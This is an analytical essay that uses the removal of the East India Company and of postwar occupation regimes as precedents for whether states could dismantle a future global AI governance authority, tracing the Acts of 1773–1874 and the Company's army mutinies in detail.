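# Ending armed chartered companies and occupation authorities: precedents for removing a global body

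## What it means to remove a body that governs by force

Several proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence would have states set up a global authority with power over the most capable AI systems. States might later regret creating such an authority and want to take its power back. None exists, so the nearest evidence on whether they could do so comes from older bodies that states had authorized to govern people by force. Trading companies conquered and taxed provinces in Asia, Africa and North America. Victorious armies ran Japan, Germany and Austria after 1945. The United Nations governed East Timor and Kosovo from 1999. Nearly all of these bodies have since lost their governing power, and how each one lost it helps show whether states could remove a stronger one.

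A global AI authority is a proposed international body with power to restrict, control or run the most capable AI systems. Proposals differ in how much force it would hold. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, one of the older proposals, describes an authority similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that inspects nuclear facilities. This authority could inspect AI systems, require audits and test for compliance with safety standards. Other proposals would gather most of the world's frontier computing power into a few monitored facilities and give an international organization the means to shut it off. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), suggest that AI could make some arrangements very hard to undo. States might use it to enforce treaties that persist "even if both parties came to regret them",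 and the constitution of a global government could last for an extremely long time because it would have no rival states to compete against. This forecast has no direct precedent, but the history of older bodies can show what removal has depended on so far.

### Companies, occupiers and United Nations governments

A chartered company held a trade monopoly and governing powers under a state charter, and in these cases it often had its own troops. The charters allowed companies to found colonies, collect taxes, mint coin, run civil and criminal courts, and make war and peace with non-European rulers (Phillips and Sharman, 2020, *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*). Investors owned the companies, and boards of directors ran them for profit. The largest, the English East India Company, came to rule about a fifth of the world's population.

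An occupation authority is the body through which victorious states govern a defeated or liberated country. The standard case is the Allied occupation of Japan from 1945 to 1952, which began under the American general Douglas MacArthur. A transitional administration is a government that the United Nations runs under a Security Council mandate until local institutions take over, as it did in East Timor from 1999 until independence in 2002.

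These bodies got their soldiers from different places. The East India Company recruited and paid its own, while an occupation authority uses the armies of the states that created it. A government that wanted to end a company's rule therefore had to consider the army the company paid, whereas one that wanted to end an occupation already commanded at least some of the troops. A transitional administration borrows its troops. In Kosovo, the Security Council authorized NATO to deploy troops and keep the territory secure, and *The Concept of International Delegation* (Bradley and Kelley, 2008) gives this as an example of a body passing on authority that states had given it.

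### Losing power, losing troops, ceasing to exist

A body is removed when it loses its power to govern, whether or not anyone dissolves it. Removal is distinct from the transfer of the body's armed forces to someone else and from its legal dissolution. All three can happen within a few months of each other, but often they don't. The Hudson's Bay Company, which had governed a vast part of what is now Canada, lost its sovereign powers by 1870 and was still in business when Phillips and Sharman wrote a century and a half later. The East India Company stopped governing India in 1858 but survived as a legal shell until 1874. In Japan, the occupation authority ended in 1952, but American troops stayed under a treaty with the new Japanese government.

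Dissolution matters least of the three events. A body that loses its legal powers but keeps its soldiers may be able to go on governing without permission, whereas one with no territory or soldiers is just a company, whatever its charter says. The date on which a legislature abolished a body therefore means little unless we also know where the troops were on that date and who commanded them.

### The principal and the governed

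A principal is the state, or group of states, that gave a body its powers and claims the right to withdraw them. The governed are the people or states over whom the body exercises power, and they may have no legal way to end it. For example, Parliament in London could pass an act ending the East India Company's rule in India, an option the people of Bengal did not have.

The word "principal" comes from a branch of economics and political science that studies what happens when one party acts on another's behalf. In *Delegation under anarchy*, Hawkins, Lake and colleagues (2006) define delegation as a conditional grant of authority, limited in time or scope, which the principal must be able to revoke. On their account, being able to remove someone does not make you their principal unless you also granted the authority. The United States Congress, for example, is not a president's principal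 merely because it can impeach him and remove him from office. It is his principal on environmental regulations if it authorizes him to design them on its behalf and can take that authority back when it dislikes the result.

By the same reasoning, a population that drives out a company or an army has expelled it without ever having been its principal. Expulsion by the governed and withdrawal by the principal may leave the same empty barracks behind, but they call for different means. The governed usually have to defeat the body or make ruling them cost more than it is worth. A principal can start with a law, a budget or an order, and sometimes needs nothing else. (A rival state may also seize a body's territory in war. That shows what force can do, and little about whether anyone can revoke a grant.)

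If delegated authority is revocable by definition, we cannot sensibly ask whether a principal might try to revoke it and fail, which is what we want to know about a powerful body. Bradley and Kelley do not require that a grant be conditional, and they treat permanence as a matter of degree, from arrangements that members can leave at once and renegotiate easily to those where the rules forbid exit or circumstances make it highly infeasible. This is a better starting point for armed bodies, because a principal claims a right to take powers back, but whether it can enforce that claim has to be found out case by case.

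Member states of a global AI authority would be both its principal and subject to its rule. States already hold both positions in a milder form with the Security Council, which they helped to empower and which can make binding decisions over the objection of any member without a veto. But the members are the principal only collectively, under whatever voting rule their treaty sets, while each is governed individually. Suppose one member out of a hundred wants the authority gone. The treaty may allow it to leave, but the authority would still exist and might go on restricting AI systems on that state's territory. The state is much closer to the position of the people of Bengal than to that of Parliament, so the precedent of one parliament taking power from one company offers it little reassurance.

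A principal's control over the body it empowers also varies. Hawkins and colleagues use "autonomy" for the range of independent action a body still has after the principal has set up its controls, and they point out that a loose mandate need not bring much of it. United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq could choose which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but constant pressure from the United States and other Security Council members left them little autonomy. The chartered companies were near the opposite extreme. Their boards delegated powers to agents overseas who, because of the distances, often did much as they liked, so both the board and its agents stood between a minister in London or The Hague and the soldiers. A London Review of Books review of Phillips and Sharman's book on the subject describes the companies' autonomy as considerable but fluctuating, so any judgment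 about who controlled a company needs a date.

### The superior-force claim

The superior-force claim is that only someone who holds more usable force than a body governing by force can remove it. People who find this obvious may have either of two claims in mind.

- Superior force is necessary for removal. A body that governs by force loses its governing power only if someone who wants it removed holds more usable force than the body does.
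- Superior force is sufficient for removal. If someone who wants such a body removed holds more usable force than it does, the body loses its governing power.

Whether superior force is necessary to remove such a body and whether it is sufficient are separate questions, and different evidence bears on each. Superior force is not necessary if a body gave up power while it was stronger than everyone who wanted it gone, perhaps because it had run out of money or because its officers thought they ought to obey the law. The claim that superior force is sufficient fails if a stronger party wanted a body gone and could not remove it within a set time. Without a time limit, a government that was stronger for eighty years, wanted the body gone throughout, and succeeded in the eighty-first would count as a confirmation.

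Bodies that lost their power are a poor sample for testing whether a condition is enough to remove one, because the sample leaves out the bodies that survived. Failed attempts earlier in each body's history partly make up for this. In 1783, for instance, the House of Commons passed a bill to move political power over India from the East India Company to a parliamentary commission, but the House of Lords rejected it. Neither vote was decided by comparing armies, and the company governed for another seventy-five years.

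Usable force is force that its holder can use against the body in question, through people who will obey the order, and with losses and expense the holder will accept. Phillips and Sharman report that in the seventeenth century the Dutch East India Company had the most powerful navy between the east coast of Africa and the Americas, while European rulers had little capacity to project power across oceans. A government could have far more soldiers in Europe than a company had in Java and still have less usable force in Java.

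One has to judge which side was stronger before looking at the outcome. If the company's defeat were itself taken as proof that its opponent was stronger, the claim would be true by definition and no case could count against it. The evidence has to be what an informed observer could have known beforehand: troops and ships within reach, supply lines, money to keep a campaign going, earlier mutinies, and declared willingness to fight. Sometimes this evidence will leave it unclear who was stronger, and then the case does not test the claim.

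A company that surrendered its charter without a fight may have been obeying the law, or it may have been yielding to a fleet that its principal never had to send. If the principal had superior force available, a peaceful ending therefore doesn't refute the claim that removing such a body requires superior force. It doesn't support the claim much either, because the principal may have succeeded for some other reason. The most informative cases are those in which the body was about as strong as its principal, or in which several principals of roughly equal strength had to agree.

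The general history of the companies only partly supports the claim. Phillips and Sharman argue that company rule was viable only while the home states stayed relatively weak and the companies kept their military and administrative costs low enough to leave a profit. By the late eighteenth century neither condition held. The growing strength of states fits an explanation based on superior force, but the second condition is financial. Two of the Dutch companies went bankrupt, and the Hudson's Bay Company accepted payment for its charter rights. War did much to raise the companies' costs, though, so it is hard to separate the effect of force from the effect of debt without examining each case.

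### Six questions for each case

Since force, law and money tangle like this, each case needs the same six questions:

1. Who could lawfully end the body?
2. Who held more usable force, judged before the outcome?
3. Who paid for the body?
4. Whom did its armed personnel obey?
5. What triggered the end?
6. What survived it?

Ending a body lawfully depends heavily on what happens if nobody acts. A sunset clause ends a body's mandate on a set date unless its overseers renew it. Without such a clause, the mandate may continue indefinitely, and if ending it takes a vote, any overseer with a veto can keep the body in place. Under a reverse veto, a measure takes effect unless all the overseers agree to block it. The four Allied powers occupying Austria accepted this rule for most Austrian laws in 1946, after which no single occupier could block those laws.

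Payment matters because a principal that funds a body can stop paying. Bradley and Kelley place bodies that depend on voluntary contributions among the least independent, and bodies with their own sources of money among the most. The East India Company came to get most of its income from Indian land taxes, which Parliament could not cut off simply by refusing to vote funds. Payment can also take the form of a buyout, in which a company or occupying state receives money in return for its governing rights or assets.

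Whether troops will obey is a separate question from how many there are, because soldiers who change sides weaken one force and strengthen the other. The precedents may also apply least well to this question. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* observes that even dictators rely on supporters who can desert them, and that automated soldiers and police built for total loyalty would remove that check.

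One party may prompt the removal of a governing body and another carry it out. In 1857 some of the Indians under East India Company rule rebelled, which led the Crown, the Company's principal, to take over the following year. Indians exchanged one foreign ruler for another. A removed body can leave behind soldiers, debts, officials and legal claims. An occupier may also keep reserved rights, which are powers it holds after handing over ordinary government. When the Western Allies ended their occupation regime in West Germany in 1955, they kept rights over Berlin and over Germany as a whole, and the last of these lapsed only in 1991.

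## How Parliament took government from the British East India Company, 1773–1874

The British Parliament took eighty-five years to remove the East India Company from the government of India. It began regulating the company in 1773, put ministers over it in 1784, ended its trade in two steps in 1813 and 1833, and transferred its territories to the Crown in 1858. Each earlier law left the company with something Parliament could not or would not yet take. Its shareholders received dividends until 1874.

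The company's shareholders met in London as the Court of Proprietors and elected its board, the Court of Directors, which sent orders to India.

### A rescue loan with conditions

The company became a ruler quite suddenly, taking control of Bengal after its troops won the battle of Plassey in 1757. In 1765 it acquired the right to collect the province's taxes. The British government wanted a share, and the company agreed to pay £400,000 a year but soon fell behind. By 1773 it owed money to both the government and the Bank of England, and almost 7,000 tonnes of unsold tea was rotting in its British warehouses.

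In 1773 Parliament rescued the company with a loan of close to £1.5 million and capped its dividend at 6 per cent until it repaid. The Regulating Act, passed the same year, put a governor general and a council of four in charge of Bengal, provided for a royal court in Calcutta, and barred company officials from trading on their own account or accepting presents. The company kept its territory, taxes, monopoly and troops. The Act worked badly in India because the council could outvote the governor general, who had no veto. Warren Hastings, the first governor general, spent years quarrelling with its members.

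### Control without patronage

The next attempt, a bill of 1783, failed in the Lords over patronage, the power to hand out well-paid posts. Its author, Charles James Fox, then a secretary of state, had named in it the commissioners who would take over the company's powers. His opponents said that these men, his political allies, would hand out Indian posts in return for support at home. George III let it be known that he would regard any peer who voted for the bill as an enemy, and after its defeat he dismissed the ministry.

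William Pitt the Younger, the next prime minister, gained control of the company's policy in 1784 by leaving most appointments to its directors. His India Act created a Board of Control of up to six privy counsellors, including a secretary of state and the chancellor of the exchequer, to "superintend, direct and control" the government of the company's territories. On war, peace and dealings with Indian rulers, the Board could send orders through a secret committee of directors, who had to forward them without telling the other directors. The directors also kept control of trade and the right to recall a governor general, which they used in 1844 to recall Lord Ellenborough against the wishes of ministers.

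Parliament also tried to hold an individual to account. The Commons impeached Hastings in 1787 for corruption and misrule, and his trial before the House of Lords lasted from 1788 to 1795. The Lords acquitted him, and the company gave him a pension. Even a conviction would have punished only one retired official and left the company's powers untouched, so impeachment was a poor way to remove a governing body.

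### The company loses its trade

From 1793 the company's charter came up for renewal every twenty years. In 1813 Parliament opened trade with India to other British merchants but let the company keep its monopoly on trade with China. *India questions in 1853*, a tract from a later renewal, calls this the only material change of that year and suggests that the war in Europe had left people with little interest in India.

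In 1833 Parliament ended the China monopoly as well. The Government of India Act 1833 let the company keep governing India until 30 April 1854, but the company now held its property in trust for the Crown, and its shareholders were entitled only to their dividend. Parliament also reserved "a full, complete, and constantly existing right" to override the governor general and to legislate for India.

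The twenty-year term was part of a bargain. In April 1833 The Gazette, the government's official newspaper, printed a resolution for shareholders to vote on, under which the company would surrender its assets only if it governed for at least another twenty years. Ministers agreed to this, but refused the company's request that Parliament see the directors' formal protests whenever the Board overruled them. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, one member of the Commons objected that twenty years was too long and wanted a break after ten. According to The Victorian Web, James Silk Buckingham, whom the company had once expelled from India, thought the idea of leaving the country to a joint-stock association "preposterous".

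Parliament had therefore taken away the company's original purpose, trade, and left it governing an empire. Lord Palmerston, then prime minister, found this odd when he reviewed the history in a debate on 12 February 1858. According to Hansard, he would have expected Parliament to follow the Act of 1784 by removing the company's political functions and letting it trade. He thought Parliament had done the opposite because commercial questions usually interested the British more than political ones. The attendance in 1833 supports his explanation. Thomas Babington Macaulay, who spoke for the bill, complained that a broken head in a London street excited more interest in the House than three pitched battles in India.

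### Government at Parliament's pleasure

The Charter Act of 1853 removed the end date from the company's rule. The company would hold India in trust for the Crown "until Parliament should otherwise provide", as Parliament later described the arrangement. The Act also gave the Crown seats on the Court of Directors, three at first and later six out of eighteen, and opened civil posts in India to competition.

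A fixed term had made Parliament reconsider the company's position every twenty years, much as a sunset clause would, but it had also promised the company that it would govern until the term ended. After 1853 there was no fixed term, so Parliament could end the company's government in any session without breaking such a promise, but it no longer had to reconsider the company's position by a set date.

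The company still ran India's government in 1853, although ministers had controlled policy since 1784 and Parliament had always claimed the right to legislate. Money is a large part of the reason it survived the early decades. Governments had come to count on the company's £400,000 a year, and when it could not pay, its debts gave them a reason to keep it in business. Later it saved them money in a different way, because India's taxes paid for India's government and no chancellor had to answer for that government's debts while the company ran it.

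The company also had allies in Parliament. Shareholders elected the directors, so anyone who bought enough stock could gain influence over the company and its appointments. *Investment and Empire in the Later Eighteenth Century* (Bowen, 1989) finds that events in Bengal in the 1760s changed who owned the stock, and examines how people manipulated it for political ends. Officials also came home rich. *The East India Company and Parliament's "Fateful Decision" of 1767* (Journal of the American Revolution, 2019) puts the number who returned between the 1760s and the 1780s at two to three hundred, and some of these men bought seats in the Commons. Some popular accounts say that about 40 per cent of members held company stock, while others say that nearly a quarter held stock or drew company pay. Neither figure is very reliable without a date and a common definition.

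This influence probably explains more about the 1770s than about the 1830s, when it did not stop Parliament from ending the company's trade. Most shareholders cared far more about that trade than about the details of Indian administration. Ignorance also played a part. *The policy-makers* (Bowen, 2009) describes most politicians of the 1760s as ill-equipped to deal with Indian problems, and Macaulay's empty benches suggest that little had changed by the 1830s.

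Patronage was the longest-lasting obstacle. Many members of Parliament disliked the company, but they disliked the thought of ministers controlling thousands of Indian appointments even more. Palmerston recalled that in 1853 a great number of speakers wanted to abolish the "double government" of Board and directors, but always asked what would become of the patronage. Parliament largely answered them by opening civil posts to competition before the Bengal army mutinied in 1857, which weakened one of the best arguments for keeping the company.

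### Mill's petition and Palmerston's answer

When ministers told the company they meant to abolish its government, it replied with a petition written by the philosopher John Stuart Mill. Mill had risen through the company's London office to become examiner of Indian correspondence, as The Victorian Web recounts. He also wrote a companion *Memorandum of the improvements in the administration of India* (1858), which covered the previous thirty years. The directors approved the petition by a large majority, and the shareholders approved it with very few dissenters. Thomas Baring, a member of Parliament who had chaired Parliament's last inquiry into India, presented it to the Commons on 9 February 1858.

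According to Hansard's report of that day, the company argued in its petition that it had won an empire at its own expense and governed it for a century without costing the British Exchequer anything. (This omitted the loan of 1773, but Indian taxpayers had indeed paid most of the cost.) Mill contrasted this with the American colonies, which Britain had lost under direct parliamentary control. The company also noted that Parliament had examined and renewed the system less than five years earlier, and that ministers were now proposing to end it without an inquiry or any charge of failure.

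A minister had held the deciding voice on Indian policy since the 1780s. Mill's best argument was that, if bad government from London had caused the rebellion, abolishing the company would give full control to the party more to blame. The petition challenged the government to hold the fullest inquiry into the mutiny and its causes. It also warned that if the company was abolished just as large numbers of British troops arrived, Indians would take this as a sign that Britain meant to interfere with their religions, which could provoke a general rising.

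Palmerston answered three days later when he asked leave to bring in his bill. He credited the company with many good things and did not accuse it of "delinquency", but he objected to the structure. Drafts of despatches went back and forth between the Board's office in Westminster and the company's headquarters in the City, and each side altered the other's work. The directors answered to shareholders, many of whom knew nothing about India, and had no such duty to Parliament. Members blamed ministers, for instance, for the hiring of ships to carry troops to India, although the company had arranged it.

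Mill and Palmerston agreed that the company and the ministry shared power. Mill concluded that Parliament could not fairly punish the company alone, while Palmerston concluded that nobody would be properly responsible until one of the two was removed. Palmerston's principle is hard to fault, but ministers had helped to create the confusion over who was responsible. In 1833 they refused the company directors' request to let Parliament see the directors' protests against the Board of Control. Those protests would at least have shown members who had decided what.

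Baring asked Palmerston which of the government's measures the company had hindered. He also pointed out that the Crown appointed only a third of the directors, whereas under the bill ministers would choose every member of the council that replaced them.

### How far the rebellion was the cause

Palmerston presented his bill as the end of a long development. He said that leading members had argued in 1853 that a complete change must come before long and that the Crown's new seats among the directors were only a first step. He was arguing for a bill, so his memory may have been selective, but others had certainly raised the question before the rebellion. In the India debate of 1853, according to Hansard, the free-trade campaigner Richard Cobden asked whether a single or a double government would be better. The statutes are also consistent with Palmerston's account, since by 1853 the company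 had no trade, no property and no guaranteed term.

But Parliament had chosen in 1853 to keep the company, and without a crisis it might have gone on doing so for years. Palmerston nearly admitted this when he said that emergencies force governments to notice defects they have long put up with, as the Crimean War had done with the army's administration. He said the double government had survived because no great event had made Parliament reconsider it. He also argued that ruling in the Queen's name would be worth "a large reinforcement of troops", which was a reason to act during the rebellion.

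The rebellion therefore explains the timing. Without it there would almost certainly have been no bill in 1858, and nobody can say how much longer the company would have governed. The powers that Parliament used and the case against double government both predated the rebellion, which gave ministers the occasion to act on them. It helped that the parties came to agree. Palmerston's ministry fell over an unrelated matter before his bill could pass. The Conservatives who replaced him had resisted it, yet they took up the transfer themselves, as Hansard's report for 9 July 1858 records.

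### The Act of 1858

*An Act for the better Government of India* became law on 2 August 1858. Section 1 transferred the company's territories and governing powers to the Queen. Section 2 required India's revenues to be collected in her name and spent only on the government of India. Section 3 gave a secretary of state the powers of both the company and the Board of Control, which ended the double government.

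Sections 7 and 8 set up a Council of India with fifteen members. The Crown appointed eight of the first members, and the company's directors elected the other seven from current and former directors. If the directors refused, or did nothing for fourteen days, the Crown could choose seven directors itself, so the company could not delay the transfer by declining to take part. The directors held the election.

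In its petition, the company had asked that, if Parliament must replace the directors, the new council be no smaller than their court and most of its members not owe their seats to the minister. Palmerston had proposed eight councillors, all chosen by the Crown for eight-year terms. The final Act came closer to what the company wanted. Councillors held office during good behaviour, and the Crown could dismiss one only if both Houses asked it to. The secretary of state could overrule them on most questions, but spending India's revenues required a majority at a council meeting.

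Under section 39, the company's land, money, stores and other property passed to the Crown, along with the debts attached to them. Shareholders kept only their stock and its dividend. Section 42 charged the dividend, the company's debts in Britain and India, and the costs of its existing treaties and contracts to "the Revenues of India alone". These revenues also paid each councillor's salary of £1,200 a year. The British Treasury paid none of these charges, and the people whose taxes covered them had no vote on the Act.

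### What the shareholders received

The Act of 1858 gave shareholders no new compensation for losing the government of India. It continued the terms they had accepted in 1833, when they gave up their trade and commercial assets in return for a guaranteed dividend of 10½ per cent. Parliament could later redeem the dividend by paying £100 for every £5 5s of it, or £200 for each £100 of stock. On the company's £6 million of stock, the dividend cost £630,000 a year and the final payment was £12 million.

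To secure the final payment, the company placed £2 million at compound interest with the commissioners who managed the national debt. The fund would have had to earn about 4.6 per cent a year to reach the required £12 million in forty years. At 3½ per cent it would have reached only about £7.9 million. The directors had asked for a fund of £3 million, which would have grown to almost exactly £12 million at 3½ per cent, but ministers refused.

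Forty years of dividends came to £25.2 million, and the redemption payment brought the total to £37.2 million. In exchange, the company had surrendered commercial assets worth more than £15 million, according to Hansard's report of a debate on 26 July 1860. If we treat those assets as a £15 million investment in 1834, the payments amount to a return of roughly 4 per cent a year. That is a respectable price for the business. The deal, made a quarter of a century before the company lost India, was therefore a buyout of assets, with little that we could call a payment for the right to govern.

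Indian taxpayers financed the 1833 settlement, but in return the government of India received the company's surrendered assets. The terms also made the company easier to remove, because a shareholder's dividend was now the same whoever governed India. In the transfer of 1858 he lost his vote for the directors and any favours that came with it, but kept his guaranteed income.

Ministers had agreed in 1833 that shareholders could ask for repayment if the company stopped governing, but the shareholders had good reason to wait, because a dividend of £10 10s on a redemption price of £200 is 5¼ per cent, well above what British government bonds paid. The dividend therefore continued until Parliament could redeem it. Hansard for 26 March 1873 records that the Commons ordered the Speaker that day to give the company written notice that Parliament would redeem the dividend on 30 April 1874.

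The East India Stock Dividend Redemption Act 1873 provided for ending the company's dividend. It allowed the secretary of state to offer shareholders other securities in place of the dividend, and it transferred the security fund to him. Some shareholders objected to losing the fund before they had their money. According to Hansard for 21 April 1873, the minister responsible replied that he had already met their main objection. The Act also provided for the company's dissolution, which followed in 1874.

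## Whom the East India Company's soldiers obeyed

The East India Company employed one of the largest armies in the world, but its strongest resistance to giving up India in 1858 was a petition. Its soldiers never had to choose between the company and the Crown, so the best evidence of whom they would have followed comes from several earlier occasions when they refused orders.

### Two armies in one country

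By 1805 the company's standing army had more than 150,000 men and was larger than the regular British Army. The vast majority were sepoys, Indian soldiers under British officers. The company kept separate armies in Bengal, Madras and Bombay, each with a few regiments of European infantry. The Crown lent regiments of the British Army to serve beside them when it saw a need, and according to the National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company*, the company usually paid for them.

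The balance among the European troops changed quickly in the 1790s. *The role of the Indian Army* (Ingram, 1973) attributes this partly to the Horse Guards, the British Army's headquarters, which did everything it could to hamper the company's recruiting. The figures for the rebellion of 1857 and its aftermath come from *The Bengal Army and the outbreak of the Indian Mutiny* (David, 2001).

| Date | Royal troops in India | Company's European troops |
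|---|---|---|
| 1793 (infantry only) | 6,000 | 6,500 |
| 1799 (infantry only) | 14,000 | 4,000 |
| Before the 1857 rebellion | 24,000 | 19,000 |
| 1859 | 77,000 | 21,000 |

Estimates of the company's Indian troops in 1857 range from about 230,000 to more than 300,000, depending on which local corps and contingents they include. By any of these counts, fewer than one in ten soldiers in British India were royal troops.

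That comparison makes the company look much stronger than it was. Its European recruits, its officers and many of its weapons came from Britain by sea, and the Royal Navy was far stronger than the company's small fleet, the Bombay Marine. Ministers could also stop supplies before they sailed. In February 1794 Henry Dundas, the minister who led the Board of Control, took 5,000 sets of arms already on board ship for Bengal and gave them to the British Army's stores.

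The officers also had strong reasons not to fight the Crown. Most went to India to make enough money to live as gentlemen in England, where they had families and hoped to retire. An officer who fought the Crown would have lost most of what he had gone to India to earn. Of the roughly 280 cadets who went out each year between 1793 and 1808, only one in four returned. In the late eighteenth century the company offered officers neither a retirement pension nor passage home. The honour they most wanted was a baronetcy, which only the Crown could give. By 1858 they had pension claims, which Parliament could protect or cancel.

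None of this made the officers obedient to the company. In *Between Mars and Mammon*, Peers (1990) describes their army as essentially a mercenary force that kept demanding a larger share of the company's revenue, and finds that European officers sometimes came close to mutiny. In at least three cases they did mutiny.

### The officers' mutiny of 1766

The first of these mutinies was about pay. Officers serving away from headquarters received a field allowance called *batta*, and the nawab of Bengal, the province's ruler, had been paying them double the normal rate. When the company took over the cost of the Bengal army in January 1766, it stopped the double payment. Officers of one brigade agreed to resign together and persuaded those of the other two to join them. *The Batta Mutiny of 1766*, an account by the family-history society FIBIS, puts the number of resignations at just under 200.

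Robert Clive, the company's governor in Bengal, learned of the plan in late April. He asked Madras for every officer it could spare and offered commissions to merchants in Calcutta. Then he went to the first brigade's station at Monghyr, gave the sepoys extra pay and ordered them to take the mutineers to Calcutta for trial. The mutineers had not planned for this and soon gave in.

Clive could call on the sepoys without their officers, and Madras found him 65 replacements. But he still needed experienced men, and he took most of the mutineers back within months. Even Sir Robert Fletcher, the commander of the first brigade, later returned to the service, though Clive had sent him for court martial as the chief instigator.

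### Who paid for the royal regiments

In 1788 the directors and ministers quarrelled over the Crown's soldiers. The Board of Control claimed the power to send royal regiments to India whenever it wished and make the company pay for them. The directors objected because they feared having to finance policies they did not control. Parliament settled the matter in the Board's favour with the Declaratory Act, so called because it declared what ministers said the law already was.

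Under the Act, ministers could use the company's Indian revenue to pay for troops who took orders from the Crown, and so build up a rival force inside the company's territory. Dundas later accepted a limit of 10,000 on the royal troops paid for from the company's revenues, and looked to the revenues of Oudh, an allied Indian state, and of Ceylon to pay for any more.

The government's majority was very small, and to get the bill through, Dundas and Pitt had to accept amendments against any increase in ministerial patronage. Ingram concludes that Dundas never again risked a clash with the company in the Commons.

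### The merger that failed in the 1790s

Dundas wanted one army in India, under the Crown, which he could also use against France elsewhere in Asia. Lord Cornwallis, governor general from 1786 to 1793, had gone to India with a plan to merge the company's army with the Crown's, but dropped it on arrival. In 1794, back in England, he drew up another plan, which would have transferred the company's whole army to the Crown while keeping the British officers of Indian regiments as a separate body.

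Those officers had a lot to lose from a merger. They rose by seniority, so each could expect a turn at the better-paid posts, while officers in the royal army advanced through patronage and by buying promotions. They also feared for their allowances. According to *Administration of Sir John Shore, 1793–1798*, an older narrative history, the new governor general told his council on Christmas Day 1795 that every regiment in Bengal had elected delegates to negotiate with the government.

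The delegates wanted a legal limit on the number of royal troops, no reduction in the company's regiments, promotion by seniority and the return of every allowance the army had ever received. If Sir John Shore refused, the officers were prepared to seize him and the commander-in-chief and take over the government.

Shore sent for troops from Madras and the Cape and asked the admiral to bring his whole squadron to Calcutta. He even accepted cavalry from the army of Sindhia, an Indian ruler. The artillery in Calcutta and several officers at Cawnpore stayed loyal to him, and the danger passed for a time. But the new regulations that arrived from London in May 1796 pleased nobody, and the protests revived. Shore gave way and granted the officers arrears of 700,000 rupees, about £70,000, and raised their allowances by the same sum a year.

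The officers had their own committee in London, and both Dundas and the directors negotiated with it. The directors gave one of the ringleaders a confidential post at their headquarters. Cornwallis had agreed to return to India to restore order, but he resigned in disgust before sailing.

The threat of force was only part of the reason the merger failed. The directors had also rejected Cornwallis's plan, because they did not want to hand their military establishment to the Crown. Ingram argues that they also feared losing the right to appoint cadets, and after that their remaining political power. They therefore sided with officers who were defying the company's own government in Calcutta. The dispute came during a war with France, a bad time to start a fight in India, so nobody found out whether the navy and the royal regiments could have beaten the Bengal army. It did show that the company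 could not rely on its officers to obey it, although they were willing to help it keep the Crown out.

### Madras, 1809

The largest of the officers' mutinies broke out in Madras in 1809. More than 90 per cent of the white officers in the company's southern territories joined it. They meant to overthrow the governor, Sir George Barlow, who had cut their allowances and suspended some of their leaders. Barlow demanded a signed pledge of loyalty from every officer and appealed directly to the Indian troops. Near Seringapatam, royal dragoons and cavalry from the allied state of Mysore attacked sepoys whose officers were leading them to join the mutineers, and the mutiny soon collapsed.

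Barlow won much as Clive had. Most sepoys would not follow their officers against the governor, and he had royal troops to use against those who did. A civil judge in Madras called the officers' aim "stratocracy", or rule by an army, and thought it the worst form of government.

A milder form of it lasted much longer. In the following decades officers argued that Britain held India by force, that the sepoys might rebel at any time, and that only the company's European officers could prevent this. One officer, Sir John Malcolm, wrote in 1830 that "this Army is our safety and our danger". Peers thinks such arguments let the officers present their private interests as the nation's. The arguments seem to have worked. In 1853, forty years after losing its monopoly of Indian trade, the company still appointed its own officers.

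The case for a separate company army depended on the officers' ability to keep the sepoys obedient. In 1857 they failed, and the case lost most of its force. This helps explain why the company fell after a rebellion that its own side had defeated, although ministers also had older objections to sharing power with it.

### The collapse of the Bengal army

The rebellion began at Meerut on 10 May 1857. Within six weeks the company had lost 39 of the Bengal army's 74 regular infantry regiments to mutiny or disbandment, and its officers had disarmed another 13. David estimates that about 36,700 of some 66,000 regular Bengal infantrymen mutinied over the whole rebellion. Their officers disarmed another 21,600, and fewer than 6,000 stayed loyal. The Madras and Bombay armies mostly continued to obey.

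The company had few European soldiers to stop the mutiny. At Cawnpore in early June, about 150 European infantrymen and a company of artillery faced three regiments of Indian infantry and one of cavalry. Soldiers who had known their commander for a long time may have been somewhat less likely to mutiny. The least disaffected of the four regiments was the 53rd Native Infantry, whose commander had spent his entire twenty-year career with it. According to one of its sepoys, most of the men mutinied only after the British general, who thought they already had, fired on their lines. But the cavalry's acting commander had also begun his career in his regiment, and it was among the first to rise.

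Historians disagree about why the sepoys rebelled. R. C. Majumdar, writing in 1957, thought the chief cause was their belief that the British meant to convert them to Christianity, which cartridges greased with animal fat seemed to confirm. David gives more weight to low pay, poor prospects, slack discipline and worsening relations with their officers. He argues that most of the active mutineers wanted to serve a restored Indian ruler, and were using a mercenary's traditional right to choose another employer. Religious fear and professional grievance could easily have worked together, but David's account fits the behavior of the many regiments that kept their ranks and organization and went to look for a prince to serve.

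To defeat the rebels, Britain sent more troops to India than it ever had before, and the number of royal regiments rose from 27 to 76. By August 1858, when Parliament abolished the company's government, the company's largest army had fallen apart and India had far more royal troops than before the rebellion. There is no sign that the company's directors considered resisting. They would have had to rely on the armies of Madras and Bombay, whose officers had little reason to fight their own country.

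### The same pay under a new employer

The UK Parliament declared in section 56 of the Act of 1858 that the company's forces "shall be deemed to be the Indian Military and Naval Forces of Her Majesty". Their terms of service, territorial limits, pay, pensions and promotion rights stayed the same, and the revenues of India covered the cost. Section 57 let the Queen change the terms for later recruits. Section 58 treated every officer's commission as the Queen's own and preserved his pension claims.

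The soldiers therefore had no financial reason to object, and the officers accepted the change. But Parliament had not asked the men whether they agreed. It assumed that soldiers who had enlisted with the company could be transferred to the Crown along with the company's stores and debts.

The first sign of trouble came after the Queen's proclamation at Allahabad on 1 November 1858, when Lord Canning, the governor general, congratulated four regiments of European cavalry on becoming part of the royal forces. Brereton points out in *The White Mutiny* that this was premature, because a royal commission was still debating the terms of their transfer.

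### The European soldiers' protest, 1859–61

Many of the company's European soldiers argued that they had enlisted to serve the company, and that the government should either release them or pay them a bounty to enlist again. The government's lawyers advised that the soldiers' transfer to the Crown was valid. In the spring of 1859 men at several stations refused duty. The protest became known as the White Mutiny, although there was little violence.

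Canning could hardly use sepoys against European troops so soon after the rebellion, and the government did not want royal regiments firing on British soldiers. In June 1859 he offered discharge and free passage home to any man who had enlisted with the company. About 10,000 accepted, roughly half the company's European force. The government was harsher with those who went on resisting, and in 1860 it executed one soldier of the 5th Bengal European Regiment and disbanded the regiment.

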